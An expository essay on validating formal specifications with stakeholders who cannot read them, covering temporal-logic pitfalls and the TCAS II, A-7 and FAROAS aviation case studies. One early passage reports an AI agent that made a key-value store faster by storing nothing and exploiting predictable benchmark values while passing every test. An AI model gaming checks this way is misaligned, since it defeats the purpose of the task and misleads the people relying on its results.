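# Stakeholder validation of formal specifications they cannot read

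## What it means to validate a specification one cannot read

A formal specification states what a system must do in a notation with exact mathematical meaning, so a computer can check whether a program or design obeys it, and can sometimes prove this for every possible run. Engineers have used the technique on aircraft systems, operating-system kernels, cloud services and robots. The specification expresses what stakeholders want, but most of them cannot read it.

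A system's stakeholders are the people who will use it, operate it, approve it or be affected by it. The requirement is what they want from the system, usually stated in ordinary language. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that AI agents write, defines stakeholders more narrowly. It counts only people with the authority to judge a system's behaviour and revise its requirements, including delegates such as product managers and compliance reviewers. That definition suits a company shipping a product, but it leaves out people who live with a system they never approved. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, which would base the safety of powerful AI systems on proofs about formal specifications, make the position of these people a pressing question.

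### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a system, or a model of it, satisfies its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. NASA's systems engineering handbook makes the same distinction for products in general: verification shows that the product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it serves its purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders. The handbook recommends validating early, on models as well as finished hardware, while corrections are still affordable, and a specification is among the earliest things that can be validated.

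Older definitions of validation are less clear. Lecture slides from UC Irvine quote a 1984 paper by the software engineer Barry Boehm that defines validation as checking finished software for compliance with its requirements. The slides then summarize validation as the question "Am I building the right product?" The two definitions conflict when the written requirements are wrong, because software can meet every requirement and still be the wrong product.

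*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) describes a function called `inc` that should add one to a number, but the programmer types `x - 1` by mistake. The function's only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer, so the code is provably correct. A proof against this specification can't catch the mistake because nobody wrote down that `inc(x)` should be greater than `x`.

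Krentsel and colleagues generalize this. A sound formal proof establishes that a program P meets the requirements R in every run that a model M of the environment allows, including cases that tests missed. It does not establish that R matches what the stakeholders intend or that M matches the world the program will run in. The first mismatch is the requirement gap, and the second is the model gap. In their example, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made the store six times faster without failing a single correctness test, but its version stored nothing. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program simply recomputed each one when asked for it. No one had thought to require the program to store the values its clients gave it.

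Proofs of real systems have run into the same limit. In 2017 two researchers broke WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, by tricking devices into reinstalling an encryption key that was already in use. Others had formally proved parts of WPA2 secure. According to Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the attack invalidated neither of the original proofs, because neither covered the flawed behaviour. Galois, a company that does such proofs commercially, partly blames summaries like "we have proved this protocol secure", which overstate what was proved and are all that a reader who cannot read the theorem has to rely on.

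*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a case from April 2026 that shows both the value and the limits of a proof. Ten AI agents had written a compression library and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In 105 million automated test runs, the verified code produced no memory errors, which is a remarkable result. But the tests also found a 156-byte file that crashes the part of the library that opens archives, which no theorem covered. There was a second fault in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof relies on. One of the main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem alone would also be true of a "compressor" that left every file unchanged.

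### Traces and temporal operators

Specifications of behaviour over time often use temporal logic. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, which is the sequence of states in one possible run of the system. For a robot working among people, each state might record whether a person is near and whether the robot is standing still. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events in steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured time and quantities, so "near" can stand for a comparison such as "distance below two metres".

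Three operators do most of the work. The glosses that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, give for them come to this:

- G x, "always": x holds now and at every later point.
- F x, "eventually": x holds at least once, now or later.
- x U y, "until": y holds at some point, now or later, and x holds at every point before that.

STL attaches a time window to each temporal operator. *ReasonSTL* (2026) defines U for traces sampled at regular intervals: x U[a,b] y holds at time k if there is a time k′ between k+a and k+b at which y holds, and x holds at every time from k up to but not including k′. The other two operators are defined from U. F[a,b] x is "true U[a,b] x", and G[a,b] x means that "not x" never holds inside the window. Readers can easily miss that x need not hold at all if the window starts at zero and y already holds at time k, because k′ can then be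 k itself.

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. A trace that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. No finite trace can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen after the trace ends. Most tasks need both kinds of property. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tests human judgement of specifications with a capture-the-flag game in which the blue robots had to avoid the red ones (safety) and also fetch a flag and bring it home (liveness).

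### One requirement, three formulas

Take the following requirement for a warehouse robot: when a person is near, the robot stops within one second and stays stopped until the person has left. An engineer might first write

G(near → F[0,1] stopped)

The formula means that whenever a person is near, the robot must stand still at some moment within the next second. That sounds right, but a robot can satisfy the formula and still reach the person if it creeps forward and halts for an instant every 0.9 seconds. A halt always follows within a second, and "F[0,1] stopped" doesn't require the robot to stay still after it halts. This is easy to miss, and Greenman and colleagues found respondents who wanted "eventually" to rule out flickering.

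The obvious repair is to add the missing half of the requirement:

G(near → F[0,1](stopped U ¬near))

The sign ¬ means "not". Within a second of any moment when a person is near, the robot must now stop and stay still until nobody is near. The creeping robot fails this requirement. But if a person sits down beside the robot and never leaves, the formula is false even when the robot stops after half a second and never moves again, which is what everyone wanted. "stopped U ¬near" is true only if ¬near eventually holds, and in this trace it never does, so the expression is false at every point.

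"Until" combines two requirements: a safety requirement that the robot not move while the person is there, and a liveness requirement that the person eventually leave. No program for the robot can guarantee the second. An engineer whose proof fails for this reason may be tempted to assume that everybody eventually leaves. The proof would then succeed, but it would not apply if the person stays.

A weaker operator drops the second demand. The weak until, x W y, holds if x U y holds or if x simply holds forever. With it the formula becomes

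G(near → F[0,1](stopped W ¬near))

This permits the robot that waits forever beside a seated person and still forbids the one that creeps.

All three versions have the same flaw. The word "near" in the formula stands for a sensor reading. If the sensor never reports a person, "near" is false at every moment. An implication with a false left-hand side is true, so the whole formula holds whatever the robot does, even if it runs somebody over. Logicians say that such a formula holds vacuously, and experienced people overlook the problem. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes an AI-written specification for a program that lists the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

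The repaired formula has another flaw, which the first attempt did not have. Suppose the sensor works but loses the person for an instant at least once in every second. At each dropout ¬near holds, so by the detail in the definition of "until", "stopped W ¬near" is true at that instant even if the robot has not stopped. Since a dropout is never more than a second away, the formula allows the robot to drive on without ever halting. A possible fix is to count the person as having left only after an unbroken absence of two seconds. The people on the warehouse floor would have to judge whether two seconds is right, since logic cannot settle that.

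The table sets out which behaviours each version permits. Each column heading shows what follows "near →" in the formula.

| Behaviour | F[0,1] stopped | F[0,1](stopped U ¬near) | F[0,1](stopped W ¬near) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops in half a second and waits until the person leaves | permitted | permitted | permitted | yes |
| Person stays a minute; robot creeps, halting every 0.9 seconds | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | no |
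| Person never leaves; robot stops and waits forever | permitted | forbidden | permitted | yes |
| Sensor never reports the person; robot drives on | permitted | permitted | permitted | no |
| Sensor loses the person for an instant in every second; robot drives on | forbidden | permitted | permitted | no |
| People come and go; robot never moves at all | permitted | permitted | permitted | safe but useless |

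The last row is there because the requirement doesn't impose any liveness condition on the robot. Whoever wrote the requirement presumably assumed that the robot would also do some work.

### Four tasks that look alike

"Understanding" one of these formulas could mean being able to do any of four things, and studies differ in which one they measure.

Paraphrasing a formula means putting it into ordinary words. A person can do this perfectly for the first formula ("whenever someone is near, the robot stands still at some moment within a second") without ever thinking of the creeping robot. A person can even paraphrase with hardly any understanding. Greenman and colleagues point out that a respondent can turn "Red U Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" by copying the words across. Writing a formula means translating an ordinary sentence into the notation, and a writer can do this faithfully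 even when the sentence left something out.

Another task is trace checking, in which the reader gets a formula and one run and decides whether the run satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues tested this separately from the two translation tasks because it directly measures whether people know what the operators mean. A computer can supply the right answer, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

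Validating a formula means judging whether L, the set of all traces that satisfy it, is the same as A, the set of traces that stakeholders would accept. The first formula is too weak because it permits the creeping robot, which is in L but not in A. The second is too strong because it rules out the robot waiting beside the seated person, which is in A but not in L. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it does reject incorrect behaviour, so the first formula is incomplete and the second is unsound. Siu and colleagues set their participants a version of this task, in which a specification counted as valid only if every plan satisfying it won the game. Scores were low, and a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, concluded that the logic remains difficult.

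Validation is difficult because nobody can inspect every possible trace. Two yes-or-no signals sampled ten times a second for ten seconds give 4¹⁰⁰ traces, roughly a 1 followed by sixty zeros. A single bad trace in L makes the formula wrong, so a person who has correctly checked a thousand good ones may still not have validated it.

The other half of the comparison is no easier, since A is not written down. Krentsel and colleagues argue that it cannot be, at least for systems in an open and changing world. People recognise unacceptable behaviour more readily than they can state the rule it breaks, and they change their minds as they see more. For example, someone may not realise that refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid out a four-figure one. This is a reason to doubt that validation ever finishes, but also a reason to involve stakeholders, because Lahiri seems right that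 there is no other authority on whether a specification is correct. Researchers have not settled how to measure success either. In their seminar report in *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues record a working group's view from September 2025 that the field lacks shared definitions of what makes a specification good.

### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

A reviewer can err by approving a specification that does not match the requirement (a wrong acceptance) or by rejecting one that does (a wrong rejection).

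For safety, wrongly accepting a specification is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one. After a wrong rejection, someone checks the specification again and finds no error, which takes perhaps an afternoon, though the harm can be greater if the engineers respond by changing a formula that was right. After a wrong acceptance, nobody has a reason to check again. Engineers build to the specification, a computer proves that the result conforms, and the proof makes everyone more confident in a robot that may creep up on people. Specifications that are too weak are the dangerous ones here, because the proof can succeed without exposing the mistake, as it does for the creeping robot. A specification that is too strong, like the second formula, tends to be discovered when the proof fails and someone has to find out why.

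In any experiment on this kind of validation, an accuracy figure means little without the rate of wrong acceptances. If ninety of a hundred specifications are right, a reviewer who approves them all scores 90% but catches none of the ten that are wrong. The rate of wrong acceptances is especially important because people seem to lean towards approval, a tendency that Siu and colleagues call affirmation bias.

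### Four workarounds

Teaching every stakeholder temporal logic is rarely an option, and people have tried four ways around it.

- A paraphrase renders the formal specification in ordinary language, and its author may be a person, a fixed program or an AI model.
- A controlled language is restricted English in which every permitted sentence has exactly one formal meaning.
- Simulation, also called animation, runs the specification or a model built from it, so that people judge behaviour instead of formulas; the STL Debugger in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which generates example behaviours from a formula, helped even its logically trained users find where a formula departed from their intent.
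- Autoformalization translates ordinary language into a formal specification automatically, now usually with an AI model, as *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) does for STL.

Unlike the rest, autoformalization spares the stakeholder from writing the formula but produces a new one that somebody still has to validate.

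## TCAS II: a formal specification reviewed by pilots and certification officials

With all four workarounds, stakeholders don't have to read the formula. In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson's software-safety group at the University of California, Irvine, instead kept changing the notation of a formal specification until pilots, airline staff and certification officials could read it. The US aviation regulator adopted the document as the official specification of TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. This project is the strongest evidence that people without training in logic can review a formal document of industrial size, although nobody measured what share of the document's errors the reviewers caught.

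### From pseudocode to an official specification

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, tracks the aircraft around an airliner and, when one comes dangerously close, displays an instruction to climb or descend. The head of the programme at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described it as the most complex system to go into the electronics of commercial aircraft. Since 1983 manufacturers had worked from a standards document written in English and pseudocode, a notation halfway between English and a program. The document had already been extensively revised six times. It described how the software should calculate but contained no real statement of what the system had to do, which made certification difficult.

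In 1990 a committee from industry and government began writing requirements in English, while the Irvine group started a formal specification as a research experiment. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) report in *Requirements specification for process-control systems* that the committee adopted the formal specification and abandoned its own draft. The formal specification was about 400 pages long.

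The reviewers were FAA employees, aircraft manufacturers, makers of TCAS equipment, airline representatives and pilots. Most were not software engineers or computer scientists. They commented on drafts throughout the design of the language.

### States, transitions and AND/OR tables

The group called its language RSML, for Requirements State Machine Language. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them along transitions. In the TCAS II specification, each nearby aircraft the system tracks has a small state machine with the states Threat, Potential-Threat, Proximate-Traffic and Other-Traffic. Because many such machines run in parallel, a five-page diagram of about 100 states can represent a system with at least 10⁴⁰ states.

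The definition of a transition gives its start and end states, the event that triggers it, and usually a condition that must hold at that moment. Most of the logic is in the conditions. One transition takes an aircraft from Threat straight down to Other-Traffic, the lowest of the four classes. With shortened names, its condition is

(lost ∧ ¬bearing) ∨ (lost ∧ ¬range) ∨ (lost ∧ bearing ∧ range ∧ ¬proximate ∧ ¬potential) ∨ ground

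where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". RSML replaces the formula with an AND/OR table:

| The other aircraft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has stopped reporting its altitude (lost) | T | T | T | · |
| has a valid bearing (bearing) | F | · | T | · |
| has a valid range (range) | · | F | T | · |
| meets the test for proximate traffic (proximate) | · | · | F | · |
| meets the test for a potential threat (potential) | · | · | F | · |
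| is on the ground (ground) | · | · | · | T |

T means the statement must be true, F means it must be false, and a dot means it can be either. A column holds if all its entries match the facts, and the table holds if at least one column does. Suppose an aircraft in flight stops reporting its altitude while its bearing is valid and its range is not. Column 1 fails on the second row, but column 2 matches, so the system stops treating the aircraft as a threat.

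The table and the formula have the same meaning, but the table has no brackets to match up, and each column is a situation that a pilot can picture. The dots also help. The five dots in column 4 mean that once the other aircraft is on the ground, nothing else about it matters. A pilot can then question whether that is right for an aircraft standing on the runway where they are about to land. The formula means the same thing but leaves those five conditions out, so the reader doesn't see them. Leveson and colleagues found that experts noticed omissions when they had to consider the dots.

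However, each table covers only one transition. A threat can also end when the aircraft fails a range test twice in a row, and that rule is defined as a separate transition. A reviewer who wants to know every way a threat can end has to find all the relevant transitions.

### What the reviewers rejected

The tables were the group's third attempt. The first used ordinary predicate logic, which the researchers found natural but the reviewers did not. The reviewers told them to come up with something else. While working on a replacement, the researchers discovered logical errors in their own formulas.

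For the second attempt, they replaced the logical expressions with English phrases and included a list showing which expression each phrase stood for. This version looked more readable but gave no appreciable advantage, because it kept the same complicated combinations of "and" and "or". This matters for any attempt to validate specifications through paraphrase, since the structure of the conditions was difficult as well as the symbols, and translating the symbols did not simplify the structure.

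Some engineers reported that the tables resembled the logic tables they already used. The group later added an English description below each one. Reviewers could have relied on the English, so their approval of the finished pages does not by itself show that they understood the tables.

At first, the researchers hid as much detail as possible at each level of the diagrams, as programmers often do. This made conditions that referred to hidden states very hard to understand, so most of the final specification has only two levels. The researchers also replaced the labels on the arrows, which cluttered the diagrams, with page references, and used fold-out sheets so that people could see the diagrams while reading the definitions.

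The group even changed what the diagrams meant. In Statecharts, the notation they started from, an input could fail to trigger a transition it clearly should have triggered, because a knock-on event had already triggered a competing one. RSML processes the external input first and the knock-on events afterwards. This rule allows a specification to loop forever, but the group accepted that risk because reviewers could easily misread the old rule.

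RSML probably should not have kept internal events, which are signals inside the model that fix the order in which its parts react and correspond to nothing a pilot could observe. Deadlines forced the group to deliver parts of the specification before they were satisfied with the notation, and the sequence of events remained hard to follow. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* (2002), Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson wrote that internal events had caused most of the errors found in the TCAS II specification. They also wrote that reviewers had trouble interpreting changes of state consistently, which meant that a reviewer could approve behaviour the specification did not describe.

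### What the reviewers' approval is worth

Leveson and colleagues report that, after a tutorial of about ten minutes on the notation, expert reviewers who knew little or nothing about computers quickly found errors in the group's first version of the model. This is good evidence that experts without a computing background can find errors in a formal specification.

Leveson and colleagues do not report how many errors the reviewers caught. A detection rate would also require the number they missed, and nobody planted known errors to see who would notice them. The researchers hypothesize that a model closer to the way reviewers think helps them find errors, but they say this still needs experimental validation.

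Reviewers certainly accepted some errors. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) mentions a prototype checker for RSML that was run on large parts of the TCAS II specification and detected errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

Official adoption adds little to this. The committee needed a requirements document, and the existing alternative was pseudocode that few people could follow. Approval is also easy to give. Slides on inspection from McMaster University (2002) point out that saying "OK" is easier than finding subtle errors, and that nobody reviews the reviewer's approval. They recommend making reviewers use the document and write down their analysis, so that others can check whether a reviewer who found no errors really looked for them.

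Airliners were already flying with TCAS II when the reviewers read the specification, which had to match the certified equipment. Leveson and colleagues first built a simple model, then had to complicate it to reproduce errors and poor decisions in the old pseudocode. A reviewer who knew the existing system could therefore check whether a page described it correctly, which is easier than judging whether the rules for an unbuilt system are right. However, a page could pass this check even though it described behaviour that no one would have chosen.

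The reviewers were also unusual stakeholders. They knew collision avoidance, had time to go through successive drafts, and could have anything they could not read changed. Someone who receives a finished specification and a deadline has none of these advantages. Leveson and colleagues conclude that formal specifications can be usable if their designers consider their readers' training. This seems right, but it concerns fitting a notation to a profession, and a table that suits an avionics engineer may not help a passenger.

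### The A-7 tables and what a machine found in them

Tables had been used in aviation before. In the late 1970s the Naval Research Laboratory wanted to rebuild the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy aircraft, but found no adequate statement of what the existing software was required to do. Heninger's *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* (1980) describes the 500-page document her team wrote to provide one. The approach became known as the SCR method, after the laboratory's Software Cost Reduction project.

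An early prose version had concealed gaps and inconsistencies, so the team invented tables that would make them visible. In a condition table, each row covers one or more modes of the system, such as a way of navigating, and its cells hold conditions. While the system is in one of those modes, exactly one condition in the row should be true at any moment, and the bottom of that condition's column gives the output.

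Heninger's team wrote the document for experienced programmers, but interviewed pilots about what should happen when equipment failed, because pilots know better than programmers whether a response would make a bad situation worse. There is little evidence that pilots also reviewed the tables. Atlee states in a set of lecture slides, *Parnas Tables*, that they did and that they found hundreds of errors of detail, but does not describe how the review worked or what it missed.

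Heninger reports that her team listed assumptions they believed would always hold for the system, and that at a meeting the maintenance engineers and programmers rejected all but four. She attributes the review's success partly to reviewers recognising errors much more easily than omissions. Writing down an assumption that might otherwise have gone unstated lets reviewers see whether it is wrong.

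Later work on the same tables supports her claim. Computer scientists at the laboratory and the engineers who maintained the flight software formed two teams that carefully reviewed a revised version before the laboratory published it in 1992. Heitmeyer and colleagues then used a program to check that the conditions in each row covered every case (coverage) and that no two of them could be true together (disjointness).

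In 36 condition tables with 98 rows, the program found 17 errors, all of them missing cases, and raised two false alarms. More than half of the errors came from a single variable that described whether slewing had yet to start, was under way or was over. Heitmeyer and Labaw (1993) explain in *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications* that the tables gave the behaviour before and after slewing but not during it.

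Three much larger tables, with 700 rows in all, define how the system changes from one mode to another. The program found 57 overlaps in them, a few of which probably involve events that cannot happen. In one, the system could enter either of two navigation modes when the Doppler radar comes into operation above 70 degrees of latitude. The entire analysis took about four minutes of computing.

Heitmeyer and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the pattern in the condition tables. When two conditions overlap, both are on the page. To notice a missing case, the reader must know every value that a variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or not given at all. The reviewers had left no overlaps in the condition tables but dozens in the far larger mode tables, so having everything on the page is evidently not enough when there are hundreds of rows to compare.

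Of the figures in the two aviation cases, these come closest to measuring what expert reviewers miss. They are not a detection rate, because nobody recorded how many errors of the same kinds the two teams had already removed. They also cover only errors that a program can detect without any information about aircraft: gaps, contradictions, circular definitions and values of the wrong type.

A rule from TCAS II shows the kind of error such a program cannot catch. An aircraft that is not reporting its altitude counts as a potential threat only if one's own aircraft is below 15,500 feet. If someone had typed 1,550 instead, the table would be just as complete and consistent, and only a person who understood air traffic would notice the mistake. Zimmerman and colleagues say that in their experience human experts find the most significant errors and omissions, though they give no count to support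 this.

It makes sense, then, to run the automatic checks first. When the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada came up for certification, people did this work by hand. David Parnas, a pioneer of tabular specifications, observed that simple checks took up too much of the reviewers' energy and distracted them from the harder questions about safety. Czerny and Heimdahl note in *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements* that programs also report spurious errors, so someone still has to sort them out. In *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024) apply automatic checks to requirements tables in Simulink, a widely used engineering tool.

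### Testing readability

In 2002, Zimmerman and colleagues tried to replace impressions from TCAS II with experimental evidence. Twelve graduate students took part, six from computer science and six from aeronautics. They received a short introduction to state machines a week beforehand. The experiment had six parts, one for each feature of a notation. In each part, the students worked with two to four specifications of the same aerospace system that differed only in that feature.

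Each question required students to find a passage, explain a piece of notation, work out what the system would do in a given situation, or edit the specification to include a change. Students also ranked the versions. Sessions had no time limit and lasted from 2¾ to 4 hours.

On three of the features the rankings and the answers make an instructive comparison:

| Feature | What the students preferred | How they did |
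|---|---|---|
| Notation for conditions | 9 of 12 ranked AND/OR tables most readable; 7 ranked logical formulas least readable | Few errors in any notation, but 4 failed to edit the formulas correctly |
| Hierarchy (states grouped inside larger states) | All 12 found it easier to read than a flat version | Half misread it without knowing; they made no such errors with the flat version |
| Internal events | 7 of 12 found the version with events more readable | 11 of 12 could not edit it correctly |

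The first row supports the TCAS II reviewers' preference in notation, but it is only weak evidence that this notation is read more accurately, since the students did well with all four ways of writing conditions. The second row is a reason to be wary of relying on reviewers' opinions, because everyone preferred the hierarchical version and half of them got it wrong without knowing it. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that subjective rankings are in some respects more important than performance, because readability is hard to measure objectively. Their result on hierarchy suggests the opposite, at least when people read to catch mistakes.

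All the aeronautics students correctly answered the questions about a table showing the structure of the whole state machine, while the computer scientists made most of their mistakes on those questions. This fits the idea that a notation works best for people who already use something like it. But the aeronautics students took almost four hours in total, compared with about three for the computer scientists, and were about as accurate. The researchers had expected knowledge of aircraft to help, but familiarity with state machines seems to have helped more.

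Zimmerman and colleagues call the study preliminary, and twelve students are too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers drew on features of five languages, two of which came from their own research group, including the one that introduced AND/OR tables. More important here, the students never had to validate a specification, whereas participants in some later controlled experiments on temporal logic did.

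The specifications were also small enough for a student to take in whole. *Making Formal Methods Practical*, by Zimmerman, Rodriguez and colleagues, describes a realistic specification, for a vertical flight control system similar to that of the MD-11 airliner. It was written in a successor to RSML that dropped internal events. The people who built the model found it easy to read and understand in reasonable chunks, but even they found it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to keep an accurate picture of the entire system in mind.

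## Air traffic separation rules: logic shown to controllers as paraphrase and simulation

The TCAS II group gave up logical formulas because its reviewers could not use them. FAROAS, a British project from the early 1990s, kept the formulas and had a computer turn them into an English text and a simulator, both of which air traffic controllers could judge. Controllers who read the text found errors in meeting after meeting, and tests of the running version exposed errors the readers had missed. The project is less informative about the simulator, which was ready only near the end.

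### The rules and the people

The FAROAS project (Formalisation and Animation of Rules for Oceanic Aircraft Separation) took four person-years, according to McCluskey, Porteous and Smith in *Formalisation and animation of rules for oceanic aircraft separation*. Controllers at Shannon in Ireland and Prestwick in Scotland apply the rules in Shanwick, the airspace over the eastern half of the North Atlantic. They compare planned flights in pairs to make sure that the two aircraft will be far enough apart vertically, sideways or along their track. The minimum distances depend on the type of aircraft, how accurately it navigates, whether it is climbing and many other factors. A manual sets them out in structured English.

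Britain's Civil Aviation Authority was developing a new flight-data system, which needed software to predict conflicts between flights. It paid a team at City University in London to formally specify what that software should do. The team had two full-time research fellows and a few managers and advisers, according to McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues (1995) in *A Requirements Capture Method and Its Use in an Air Traffic Control Application*. The report on the last validation meeting dates from December 1993.

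The team wrote the rules in many-sorted first-order logic. First-order logic can state that something is true of every object or of some object, and "many-sorted" means that each variable stands for an object of one kind, such as a flight level, a time or a segment (one straight stretch of a planned flight). The language has no temporal operators, because times are treated as objects. An early draft used set notation, which put the client off. The team then gave the predicates long English names taken from the controllers' own vocabulary. The specification had about three hundred rules, and data on airfields and aircraft later brought it to more than a thousand statements.

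### One rule in two forms

The project's tool set, FREE (Formal Requirements Engineering Environment), generated the controllers' text by replacing the logical symbols with words and spreading the result over several lines. Here is what that does to a rule about supersonic aircraft, with the names shortened:

| In the logic | In words |
|---|---|
| (Seg1 and Seg2 are_under_oceanic_rules) | IF Seg1 and Seg2 are under oceanic rules |
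| & (Level1 is_in_range_of Seg1) | AND Level1 is in the range of Seg1 |
| & (Level2 is_in_range_of Seg2) | AND Level2 is in the range of Seg2 |
| ⇒ | THEN |
| (min_vertical_sep_for Level1 and Level2) = 4000 | the minimum vertical separation for Level1 and Level2 is 4000 |
| ⇔ | IF AND ONLY IF |
| (one_or_both_of Seg1 and Seg2 are_supersonic) | one or both of Seg1 and Seg2 are supersonic |
| & (both Level1 and Level2 are_above FL 430) | AND both Level1 and Level2 are above FL 430 |

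FL 430 is flight level 430, or 43,000 feet. Two aircraft must be 4,000 feet apart vertically if and only if at least one is supersonic and both are above 43,000 feet.

The right-hand column is barely a paraphrase, since it keeps the structure of the formula. The TCAS II reviewers had gained little from a similar rewording, but McCluskey and colleagues report that the controllers understood both the logic and the text, and that the text stimulated debate. One likely reason is that these rules came from a manual the controllers already used, and many had a simpler structure than a TCAS II transition. However, McCluskey and West (1998), in *Towards the Automated Debugging and Maintenance of Logic-based Requirements Models*, admit that the controllers found the lower-level rules, about geometry and basic objects, tedious to read.

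Readable names such as "under oceanic rules" can also look self-explanatory even though their meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the specification. The team drew tree diagrams to help readers trace a phrase to the rules that define it.

### Five ways of looking for errors

The validation plan combined five methods:

1. A parser checked each rule against a grammar that fixed every permitted phrase and the kind of object that could fill each slot. It found errors "too numerous to count".
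2. A translator turned the specification into a program, and the team compared the program's answers with the expected ones. Some test cases were past conflict scenarios from the client, and the team wrote others to exercise the lower-level rules.
3. Controllers and other experts read the generated text at meetings, first to check its scope and later to check individual rules. They found omissions as well as errors, some trivial and some serious.
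4. The team proved by hand that the rules were consistent, by constructing an example in which all of them were true. The proof exposed one error.
5. A simulator let controllers enter flight plans, ask whether they conflicted and request an explanation. It named the segments in conflict and the separation they violated.

*The Validation of Formal Specifications of Requirements* (McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues, 1996) describes two rules that the experts corrected at the last meeting. One was the supersonic rule above, which had said FL 450 instead of FL 430, so it did not require 4,000 feet between two aircraft at 44,000 and 45,000 feet, even if one was supersonic. Grammar and consistency checks could miss this error, as they could miss a mistyped altitude in TCAS II. The other rule, which determined which segments the separation standards covered, referred to the Shanwick area instead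 of oceanic control areas in general.

Testing caught two errors about the boundaries of vertical separation that earlier meetings had missed. So experts can accept a wrong limit even when the rule is in plain words and they know the subject well. Testing had apparently missed the FL 450 mistake, since it was found at the only meeting held after the first round of tests.

Tests and proof found relatively few errors, but this does not show that reading works better. The meetings began well before the tests and had already removed many errors, and the test set was far from exhaustive. As with TCAS II, nobody planted known errors.

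Reading made faults easier to locate than testing did. Someone who objects to a rule has already found the fault, but a failed test involves many rules and doesn't show which is wrong. Reading was slow, though. Each meeting covered only part of the specification, and the experts concentrated on the top-level rules for conflicts and separation. McCluskey and colleagues conclude that checking the whole specification this way was impracticable. The team could rerun the tests after every change, whereas each new reading needed another meeting.

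There is much less evidence about the simulator. McCluskey and colleagues give no separate count of the errors it exposed. It was useful at the last meeting for trying out corrections, after the team had fixed errors on the spot and generated a new program.

The project ended once the team had corrected the errors found at the final meeting and three of the five methods then ran without error, which was the criterion agreed in advance. This was a reasonable way to finish on time. But errors in important rules were still coming to light at the final meeting, so another meeting might well have revealed more.

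### How a specification is made to run

A formula states a condition, but a simulator also needs a procedure for checking whether the condition holds. FREE therefore translated the rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of statements of the form "this is true if those are true". Prolog answers a question by searching for a proof. The translator turned "if and only if" into "if", and "there is a segment such that" into a search through the available segments.

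Translation into Prolog can change what follows from a rule. One of the project's rules says, in effect, that two aircraft conflict at some time from t₁ to t₂ if and only if they conflict at t₁, or at some time from the next whole minute to t₂. It applies only if t₂ is no earlier than t₁. If a search reaches the last minute, t₂, without finding a conflict, the interval left to check runs from t₂ + 1 to t₂. That interval is empty, so the rule doesn't apply to it, and the logic alone never establishes that there is no conflict. Prolog still answers "no conflict", because it treats whatever it cannot prove as false. That is surely the answer the controllers wanted, but it depends on a Prolog convention that was not part of the rule they had read.

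A translator can also introduce mistakes, so anyone who judges a specification by watching it run is judging the translator too. West and McCluskey (2001), in *The application of machine learning tools*, traced one wrong result to a comparison of two aircraft's speeds. The rule was correct, but the computer calculated the difference as 0.0199999… instead of Mach 0.02, so a test for equality failed.

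Computer scientists have disagreed about whether specifications should be executable. As West and McCluskey recount, Hayes and Jones objected that executable languages make specifications harder to reason about, and that such reasoning is itself a way of validating them. Fuchs replied that customers need to see what a specification does. Tony Hoare compared three versions of a specification for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and found that each version closer to a working program was harder to understand. FAROAS sensibly wrote the rules before choosing the programming language, so that programming constraints would not distort the text.

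Conflict prediction is also unusually easy to simulate, because the specification treats the planned flights as fixed and gives one yes-or-no answer for each pair. A specification of behaviour over time usually permits many different runs, so a person or a tool has to choose which one to show. For the first warehouse-robot formula, an animation might show a robot that halts promptly and waits, and a viewer could approve it without seeing the creeping robot that the formula also permits.

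### Who chooses the scenarios

In a follow-up project, IMPRESS, the researchers tested the specification on real flight plans that controllers had cleared on a given day. They compared each plan with a number of those cleared before it and checked whether the specification found a conflict. Since controllers had cleared the flights, the researchers expected no conflicts.

This was a good way to find rules that were too strict. The authorities had begun to let certain aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart instead of 2,000 at levels between 33,000 and 37,000 feet, but the specification still had the old rule. In 5,040 comparisons, McCluskey and West found 96 false conflicts caused by the change. For one pair of aircraft, at 34,000 and 35,000 feet, the program's explanation gave the required vertical separation as 2,000 feet and the actual separation as 1,000, so anyone who knew the new rule could see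 what was out of date.

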